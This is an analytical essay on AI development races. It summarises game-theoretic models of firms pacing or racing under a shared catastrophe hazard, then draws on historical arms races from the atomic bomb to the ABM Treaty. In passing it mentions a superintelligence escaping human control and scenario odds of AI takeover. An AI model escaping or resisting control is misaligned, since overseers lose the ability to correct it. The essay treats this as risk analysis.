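In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like, anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. The risk depends only on the leading firm's capability, so a follower that catches up adds none.

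A firm's profits rise at rate α with each unit of its own capability and fall at rate β with each unit of its rival's. If two tied firms both race, their profits therefore grow at rate α − β. A firm that paces advances exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

Take two firms that are tied on the threshold, each earning 1 a year, with a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ above the threshold. If they pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, and each firm is worth

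1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, profits grow at α − β while the chance of having survived shrinks at rate λ, so each is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The discount rate cancels out. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, and the hazard must be at least that large for the firms to prefer pacing. If α − β is 0.10 a year and g is 0.5, racing adds five percentage points of growth, so the firms prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 5% a year. With a discount rate of 15%, both options are worth 10 at that hazard. If the hazard rises to 8%, pacing is still worth 10 but racing is worth only 7.7.

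At a hazard of 4% a year, both firms would rather race, even though they would face a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. They consider only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to slow down if they cared about the wider losses.

Two firms can prefer pacing and still race. For a constant hazard, the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium is the same 5%. A firm on the threshold can always secure at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does, so it will not keep to a pace that is worth less. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which depends on α itself and not only on the difference between α and β. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, this cutoff is 15%.

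| Hazard a year | Do tied firms prefer pacing? | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | No | Yes | No |
| 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15% | Yes | No | Yes |

The 15% comes from the case of a leader on the threshold whose rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to speed g for a while, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but escapes the hazard. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profits either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. Above 15%, the leader gains by slowing down even though its lead shrinks. A firm tied with a racing rival can't escape the hazard this way, because the rival would push the frontier into danger on its own.

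Between 5% and 15%, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in this middle range, with different numbers, in which one firm has a small lead. Against a rival determined to race, the leader gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. Pacing lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race from the start. If the rival would respond by pacing too, the leader would pace.

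(When the hazard rises as the firms get further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The three regions stay the same.)

Pacing also has to begin early enough. Capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. If safety is far behind, the firms would be exposed to that danger through a long wait, so they race instead.

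The model depends most on there being a safe speed that both firms can see. Its safety threshold advances at a steady, known rate whatever the firms do, but nobody in the real world can observe such a threshold. The two cutoffs also depend heavily on that rate, g. If g is 0.8, they fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. As g approaches zero, they rise towards 10% and 30%, because keeping pace with safety research that barely advances means almost stopping. So optimism about safety research can favour restraint, since a firm that expects safety to catch up soon gives up less by waiting. The hopium argument is about a different belief, that control will arrive in time even if everyone races.

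### What secrecy does to restraint

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capabilities immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm releases each new model after a fixed lag L, and that its rival cannot see the model until then. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are now moving at full speed. A longer lag therefore increases what a firm can gain by cheating.

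With the numbers from the example and a discount rate of 15%, their formula puts the longest lag at which pacing can survive at about six months for a hazard of 5.5%, one year for 6%, and almost six years for 10%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Below a hazard of 5% pacing fails whatever the lag, and above 15% it can survive any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal progress. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show why this is difficult, because evidence of a company's progress can also reveal its methods. In this version of their model, they also assume that an unreleased AI system creates no risk, which is optimistic after the attack on Hugging Face.

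*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), from two months earlier, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. Slow detection can then be even worse. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, the race ends no later than the point where the hazard equals the extra profit growth from going further, because whoever stops there knows that the other will stop too. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

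In the model, each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that will soon learn that its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to stop first. As detection gets faster, an immediate stop by both firms can therefore become unsustainable, then sustainable again only once detection is very fast.

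A long pause makes secrecy more dangerous as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause between two countries whose stock of computing power keeps growing. The later a secret project starts, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other country has to respond. If the growth in compute doubles the speed of research every year, a project that would take 12 months from the start of the pause takes seven if it begins a year later, and less than four if it begins after two years. But a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer.

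### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A company may hurry because it wants to win, or because it ignores part of the danger it creates for others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons. In the paper's model, three companies go through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps that share throughout the takeoff. It spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys what all three stand to gain.

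The hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge grows. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slower companies reach each level with more knowledge, but they also spend more months exposed to the hazard at that level.

The main inputs are a scenario, as Gan acknowledges. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario has three companies and a full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A strict regime of risk assessments reduces that chance to around 40%. The proposal gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and describes its authors as "highly uncertain" about takeoff speeds and the difficulty of alignment.

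Gan then asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before the companies accepted it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three to maximise their combined payoff, the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of hazard, which equals the loss from receiving the gains a month later. A company that decides alone counts only the danger to its own stake, so it requires a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points.

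The contest for the prize adds far more. In Gan's calibration, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. The prize is half the total value at stake, and the company faces two rivals, so the contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 points. A racing company therefore refuses a month of delay unless the delay removes about 8.3 points of hazard, 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

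| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

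The common rule stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so the research share can be tiny. If governments would accept only a one-year delay, the best common rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The share of the added risk that comes from the prize depends on the order in which the two motives are removed. In the table, removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would, or 91% of the gap. If each company first counts all the danger that its own research creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two motives multiply each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. Gan's average over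 both orders is 65%.

Gan also assumed that companies spend half their compute on research, then chose the strength of the contest that would produce that speed. At a full-speed risk of 75%, waiting costs and the shared hazard could not explain the speed on their own, so the contest had to make up the difference. At a risk of 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, no strength of contest fits, because the other two motives alone push the companies past 50%. A reader who puts the risk at 5% or 10% therefore does not need a fierce contest to explain a fast race.

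The gap between 75% and 6% also depends on the assumption that safety improves with time. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen their exposure, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

### What would slow these companies down

More companies make the race faster. With two companies, a month of delay has to remove 5.0 points of hazard; with three, 8.3; and with four, 10.6. With four, every company reaches the highest research share the model allows, 95%, which leaves nothing for customers. The model gives no value to customers' money, which real companies need, so the extreme speeds deserve less weight than the finding that more companies race faster. The model also assumes that each new company brings its own compute and that the total hazard at any given speed stays the same. If each company instead adds its own hazard, the companies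 may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples, which go up to five companies.

Open source would remove both motives if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead of the others by going faster. Each company's research would also advance a frontier they all share, so each would weigh the full danger against the full benefit, and they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, which restores some of the incentive to race. The model also doesn't include foreign rivals, who can read the published findings.

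One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that competitors slow down after a credible commitment. In Gan's model with three companies, a small cut by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without it, but speed up if it is worth less.

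Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" here means AI of every kind.) The Accord does not limit speed. A company that passes every audit still gains as much as before from arriving a month earlier, so the audits alone do not slow the race.

They could still make it safer. If they led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule with the same spending on safety would bring the risk down to 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%.

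A cut of 21 percentage points would be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement. Gan's conclusion about speed also leaves out a possible benefit of audits, because the companies in his model choose their research share only once and so cannot use an auditor's report to respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor who told each company how far the others had got could help them keep a common pace. But the Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so their rivals may never see them.

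### Whether danger slows a race

In all three models, AI becomes safer with time, and a party that speeds up endangers everyone but counts only its own losses. The models differ on what happens as the danger grows. In Tan's, a worse catastrophe does not reduce the advantage of going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a higher hazard can lead rivals to stop racing and move at the same pace. In Gan's, companies speed up when safety research improves and, by the same reasoning, should slow down when the danger rises.

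The models disagree partly because Tan varies the size of a catastrophe, while the other two vary its probability. A low enough chance of control ends the race in Tan's model too. The rest of the disagreement comes from how much one party can achieve by slowing down. In Tan's model, a state that waits achieves nothing, because its rival deploys at once with the same odds. In Gan's model, each company can reduce only its own third of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader on the safety threshold can keep everyone safe until its rival catches up.

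The last case looks out of reach for a single American company, since its closest competitors are only weeks behind. American companies as a group have a longer lead over China, so if they slowed down together, they could hold the frontier back for a while, even if Chinese companies kept racing.

The models also differ on whether transparency helps. Tan warns that a state might deploy an unsafe system in desperation if it could see that its rival was about to finish, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that openness about internal progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In Tan's model the first deployment ends the game, so a state that learns it is about to lose can respond only by deploying first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to cheating by racing, and that threat deters them from cheating. Transparency is therefore more likely to help early in a race than near its end.

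Danger can slow a race only if the parties recognise it. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is not an equilibrium when both firms know that the hazard is 20% a year. If both wrongly believe that it is 4%, they race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 86%.

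## What earlier weapons races show about mistaken beliefs

The course of an arms race depends on what the parties believe, and historians can now compare those beliefs with the facts for the major weapons races of the last century. Several of those races were driven by false beliefs about the rival, and they seldom stopped when those beliefs were corrected.

### The German bomb

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Nazi Germany. Two German chemists had split uranium in Berlin in 1938, and according to the Nuclear Museum, many physicists feared that Germany had as much as a two-year lead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before any American bomb would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *When did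 the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work. He assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own, and his conclusion also supported the bigger effort he wanted.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew but wrong about what they would do with it. At about the time he wrote, they concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort, for which they could hardly spare the resources, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept a small research programme on reactors. They were just as wrong about the race as Compton, but they underestimated their rivals. Ten German physicists in British custody believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima, as Bernstein and Cassidy (1995) recount in *Bomb Apologetics*.

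The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat the matter as settled while any definite possibility remained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was telling them that it had been in one. The Alsos mission followed the advancing armies to seize German laboratories, papers and scientists. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time.

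The project went on, and its target shifted to Japan. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He writes that colleagues who had joined out of fear of Hitler stayed most often because they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. In his view, most of the scientists had no qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

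These are one man's recollections after 40 years, but Wellerstein's documents support the larger point. Fear of Germany started the project, but by the time the evidence removed that fear, the project had other purposes. The same evidence might have had more effect in 1942, before the United States had built the factories.

### The hydrogen bomb

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The government consulted its chief scientific advisers on nuclear matters, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but unanimously advised against making that effort. Its main worry was that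 the bomb's power would have no natural limit, because adding more deuterium, a cheap fuel, would always make a bigger explosion.

Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test from a distance, and that its stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against anyone who broke the pledge.

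President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in a seven-minute meeting in January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, who was later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. His advisers nodded, and he answered that in that case "we have no choice". He was right about the Soviet Union on this point. It made a parallel decision at about the same time or earlier, and Bundy found no evidence that it hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

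The belief that waiting would have been disastrous holds up less well. The physicist Herbert York compared the two programmes test by test in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The United States exploded a 10-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some fusion but yielded only a few hundred kilotons, probably less than the largest American fission bomb. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of the American kind in November 1955. York estimated that if the United States had waited until the 1953 Soviet test to start a crash programme, it would have had a multimegaton bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. At worst, it would have been a few months behind, with a far larger stock of fission weapons. He thought that without the 1952 test, which had shown Soviet scientists that a better design existed, the Soviet bomb would more likely have come years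 later.

York thought restraint had much less than an even chance of preventing the hydrogen bomb altogether, but he considered the risk small enough to be worth taking. Bundy accepts the technical case but rejects the political one, because a president who had held back and then watched the Soviets apparently break through would have suffered serious political damage. York also made his argument knowing the test dates, which Truman did not know when he had to decide.

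In this race too, the Soviets held a mistaken belief about their rival. In 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on a report about American hydrogen bomb research. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* says the report was so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort and set up a second team of theorists, which included Sakharov. Within months Sakharov had invented the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. York writes that the American work had in fact never had a very high priority. When Truman's advisers assumed in 1950 that the Soviets were going ahead, they were right, partly because the Soviets had earlier wrongly assumed the same about the Americans.

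Bundy's main complaint is that nobody showed Truman a third course, which was to agree with the Soviet Union to ban tests of hydrogen bombs. Neither government could be sure its weapon worked without a test, and each could detect the other's tests without sending inspectors. Such a ban was possible only before the first test. No representative of either government ever raised the question with the other, and secrecy kept nearly everyone who might have suggested a ban out of the discussion. No one knows whether Stalin would have agreed.

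### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead to the United States, and in October it launched the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that they were falling dangerously behind. Howard Stoertz's declassified paper in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) traces the official forecasts. In September 1961 an intelligence estimate since published by the State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), corrected them.

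| Date of the estimate | Period it refers to | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | mid-1961 | about 50 launchers |

Even the lowest of these numbers was probably too high. According to a 1963 American estimate in the State Department's records, the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile at only four launchers, not counting the test range. The forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times that number.

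The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests and almost none about production or deployment. Stoertz writes that they would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. The Soviet Union could build many missiles and seemed to have every reason to, so the analysts decided that a lack of evidence for deployment did not mean a lack of missiles. Groves had reasoned the same way about the German bomb. Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one. Meanwhile, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the impression of great strength.

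Better intelligence, much of it from aircraft and satellite photographs, made the next forecasts far more accurate. The September 1961 estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force expected about 250. In October 1963 American intelligence put the number at 105 to 120.

The United States continued its build-up after learning that the missile gap did not exist. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, Bird and Bird write that the gap was "merely a product of ignorance" and that the United States had been ahead all along. By the time anyone knew this, Washington had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. The new estimates helped to put military spending on a more rational basis, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the country would not have needed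 such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union meanwhile began its own build-up, and by about 1970, a decade later than feared, it had more ICBMs than the United States.

### A secret programme behind a treaty

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, did much of the work. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

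Ken Alibek, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote in a 1999 memoir that he and his colleagues had taken for granted that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites and found no weapons programme. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. The diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed the Soviets false reports of a continuing secret American programme, perhaps without considering that the Soviets might respond by enlarging their own.

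It is uncertain how much the belief that the United States was still developing biological weapons influenced Soviet leaders. The belief also suited the ministries and laboratories that depended on the Soviet programme, and Alibek had an interest in presenting himself as deceived. But the Soviet Union continued its programme for two decades after the United States had ended its own and truthfully said so in public. Without inspections, Soviet officials had no good way to tell whether the renunciation was honest. President Yeltsin banned the work in 1992, but Western governments continued to doubt that the military laboratories had complied.

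### Two races that slackened

Before the First World War, Germany tried to build a battle fleet so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, assumed that Britain could not afford to stay far enough ahead and would never settle its quarrels with France and Russia. Both assumptions were wrong. Britain, in turn, overestimated how fast Germany would build ships. In 1909 British ministers warned that Germany might have 17 modern battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912, and after a public outcry Britain ordered eight of its own in a single year. Germany had nine in the spring of 1912.

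By then the German government was moving money from the navy to the army, and in early 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept Britain's proposed ratio of 16 battleships to 10. The two countries never signed a naval agreement, and Britain kept building. Germany eased off because its leaders saw that more ships would not get them what they had wanted from the race. The army also needed the money, so it is hard to say how much that realisation mattered on its own, and giving up the naval race did not prevent war in 1914. Still, it is a rare example of a great power slowing down in an arms race while its rival continued.

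The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also resulted partly from a judgement about what a weapon could do. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists argued that the attacker would always have the advantage, because extra warheads and decoys cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. They concluded that a defence would provoke a larger attack force and leave nobody safer. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later, his government signed the treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites. The two countries soon reduced the limit to one.

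Historians disagree about what changed Soviet minds. Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit to years of private discussion between Soviet and American scientists, including at the Pugwash Conferences, which Rotblat helped to found after leaving the bomb project. Others think Moscow mainly feared losing a contest in defensive technology to the United States. Each side could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, which was not possible for biological weapons. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, but it did not limit offensive missiles, and both countries soon fitted theirs with several warheads each.

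### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

None of these weapons threatened to destroy its maker simply by working, but for a short time in 1942 some physicists thought the atomic bomb might do so. At a meeting in Berkeley that summer, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Compton in person.

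Compton recalled in a 1956 memoir that he had thought it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He had this reaction the same summer he was urging the government to hurry because German bombs might fall in 1943. He feared losing the race as much as anybody, but by his own account he would have chosen to lose it rather than take a real chance of ignition.

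Hans Bethe soon worked out that a bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic test. Very hot air gains energy from fusion but also loses it as radiation, and a fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than anyone expected, and the losses were still greater at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and at just over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat the air anywhere near that temperature, and if one had, a further effect would have drained away more energy. The three still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

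Before the Trinity test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that such a probability ever existed, and the 1946 report does not contain one. The physicists compared energy gains with losses and found a safety margin. Tegmark and his colleagues have nonetheless borrowed the idea for AI with their "Compton constant", an estimate of the chance of losing control.

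Fear of ignition may have reached the German side as well. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote after the war that Werner Heisenberg could not assure him in 1942 that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. But Speer's memoirs are self-serving, and cost is enough to explain the German decision.

Nuclear physicists sometimes got such calculations wrong. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, including one crewman who died. The yield was 2.5 times the prediction, a larger factor than the narrowest safety margin in the ignition report, although that margin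 applied only at unreachable temperatures and under assumptions chosen to overstate the danger. The physicists of 1942 knew to ask whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and could err on the side of caution in answering, but nobody questioned the assumption about lithium until after the 1954 test.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Ferguson compares the present American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he calls the nuclear analogy "admittedly imperfect." He argues that China should want arms control now because it is behind and therefore exposed. This looks doubtful, because the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in the late 1940s and, as Ferguson notes, was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in the 1970s.

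Other scholars think the bomb is the wrong comparison. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than any single weapon. Jeffrey Ding, who has studied the industrial revolutions, finds that the countries that gained most from such general-purpose technologies were those that spread them widely through their economies, whether or not they had them first. If AI is like that, a lead of a few months matters little and much of the hurry is pointless. This is a strong objection to treating today's AI as a weapon, but a weaker one to the fear of a superintelligence, which might give its owner a decisive advantage or escape control before slow diffusion could matter.

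Another difference is that governments ran the nuclear programmes, whereas competing companies build AI and sell it to the public. AI development is also harder to monitor from a distance. Distant instruments can detect a nuclear test, and photographs can reveal a missile site, but a company can train a new model in a data centre that looks the same as before. Fermi and Rabi's pledge, Bundy's test ban and the 1972 treaty all relied on monitoring from a distance. Some proposals to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening them also rely on it, so they face this difficulty.

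The hopium argument differs from these earlier cases most importantly in the kind of mistake it alleges. Groves, the missile analysts and the Soviet weapons scientists misjudged a rival, but they were right to think that their own weapons would do roughly what they wanted. The hopium argument alleges a mistake about the technology itself, which both sides could be making at once. Spies and satellites can correct a false belief about a rival, though the rival may be staging what they see. A false belief about technology is in one way easier to correct, because each side can investigate its own systems without having to trust anyone, but the investigation may never be conclusive. Oppenheimer's committee noted that only building and exploding a hydrogen bomb would establish whether a design worked. If the same is true of controlling a superintelligence, the only conclusive test would be to build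 and run one, which is the experiment people most need to avoid.

The history also gives a reason to think that correcting this kind of belief might do more than it did at Los Alamos. After November 1944 the atomic bomb was still useful to its builders, against Japan and later against the Soviet Union, so the project could continue with a new purpose. An AI that nobody can control has no such second use. A company might still keep building for the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave, including curiosity and careers, or because it put the chance of control at 10% rather than zero. Building at those odds would mean accepting far more risk than Compton's threshold, if he had one, allowed.

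## Why companies race while asking to be slowed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had reasons to carry on that had nothing to do with Germany. AI company leaders also have reasons to race that don't depend on China or on any belief about control, because they need to keep their investors, customers and staff. In 2026 several of them said publicly that the whole field should slow down, and Anthropic delayed some of its own work. Their later actions give some idea of how strong those other reasons are.

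### What a company loses by stopping

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that the chief executive of every main AI company "wants to disarm". He said in February that none of them can do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and its investors would remove the chief executive (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

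Investors have a lot at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the same week, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident decisions about safety. OpenAI was reportedly still trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A private company avoids the daily pressure of a public share price, but investors who buy in at that valuation still expect it to grow.

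Russell's prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it by stopping. Investors have reacted calmly to smaller steps. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the company's first delays, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is much less drastic than stopping.

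Revenue from one AI model helps pay for the next. A company that sells weaker models than its rivals for half a year loses customers, and then has less to spend on the compute it needs to catch up. Bove reports that analysts expected American spending on AI to exceed $600 billion in 2026.

A company's best model is now also one of its main research tools. On 6 September OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, adds that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth a day, or more than $1.75 million over 250 working days. At Anthropic, according to company figures summarised by Fudan University,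 Claude had written over 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

None of these figures measures progress directly. An agent's day of work may be worth much less than a researcher's, and more code does not mean better research. But a company that stops training new models loses both sales and the speedup each new model would have given to work on the next one.

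Companies also worry about losing staff. Elite engineers are scarce, and those who want to work with the strongest models can move to whichever company has them. This worry can also favour caution, since some researchers will leave a company they think is going too fast.

If no company can risk slowing down alone, the obvious answer is for all of them to slow down together, but competition law makes that difficult. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because customers usually pay more for less, and a court could see an agreement to hold back better models in much the same way. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Sam (2026), a critic of the industry, calls the proposed slowdown "otherwise inappropriate collusion" in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their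 product choices*.

The law does not stop a company from being careful on its own. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The legal difficulty is greatest for an agreement to limit speed, which is also what companies in a prisoner's dilemma would need most.

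### The race to the top

Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough, and then co-founded Anthropic, which builds the same technology. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Anthropic as calling this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to people who care less about safety.

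Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", meaning that competition can spread good practice, not that safe AI must be built before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can judge AI companies better if one of them describes its risks in detail.

Amodei also describes how the strategy works in recruitment. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

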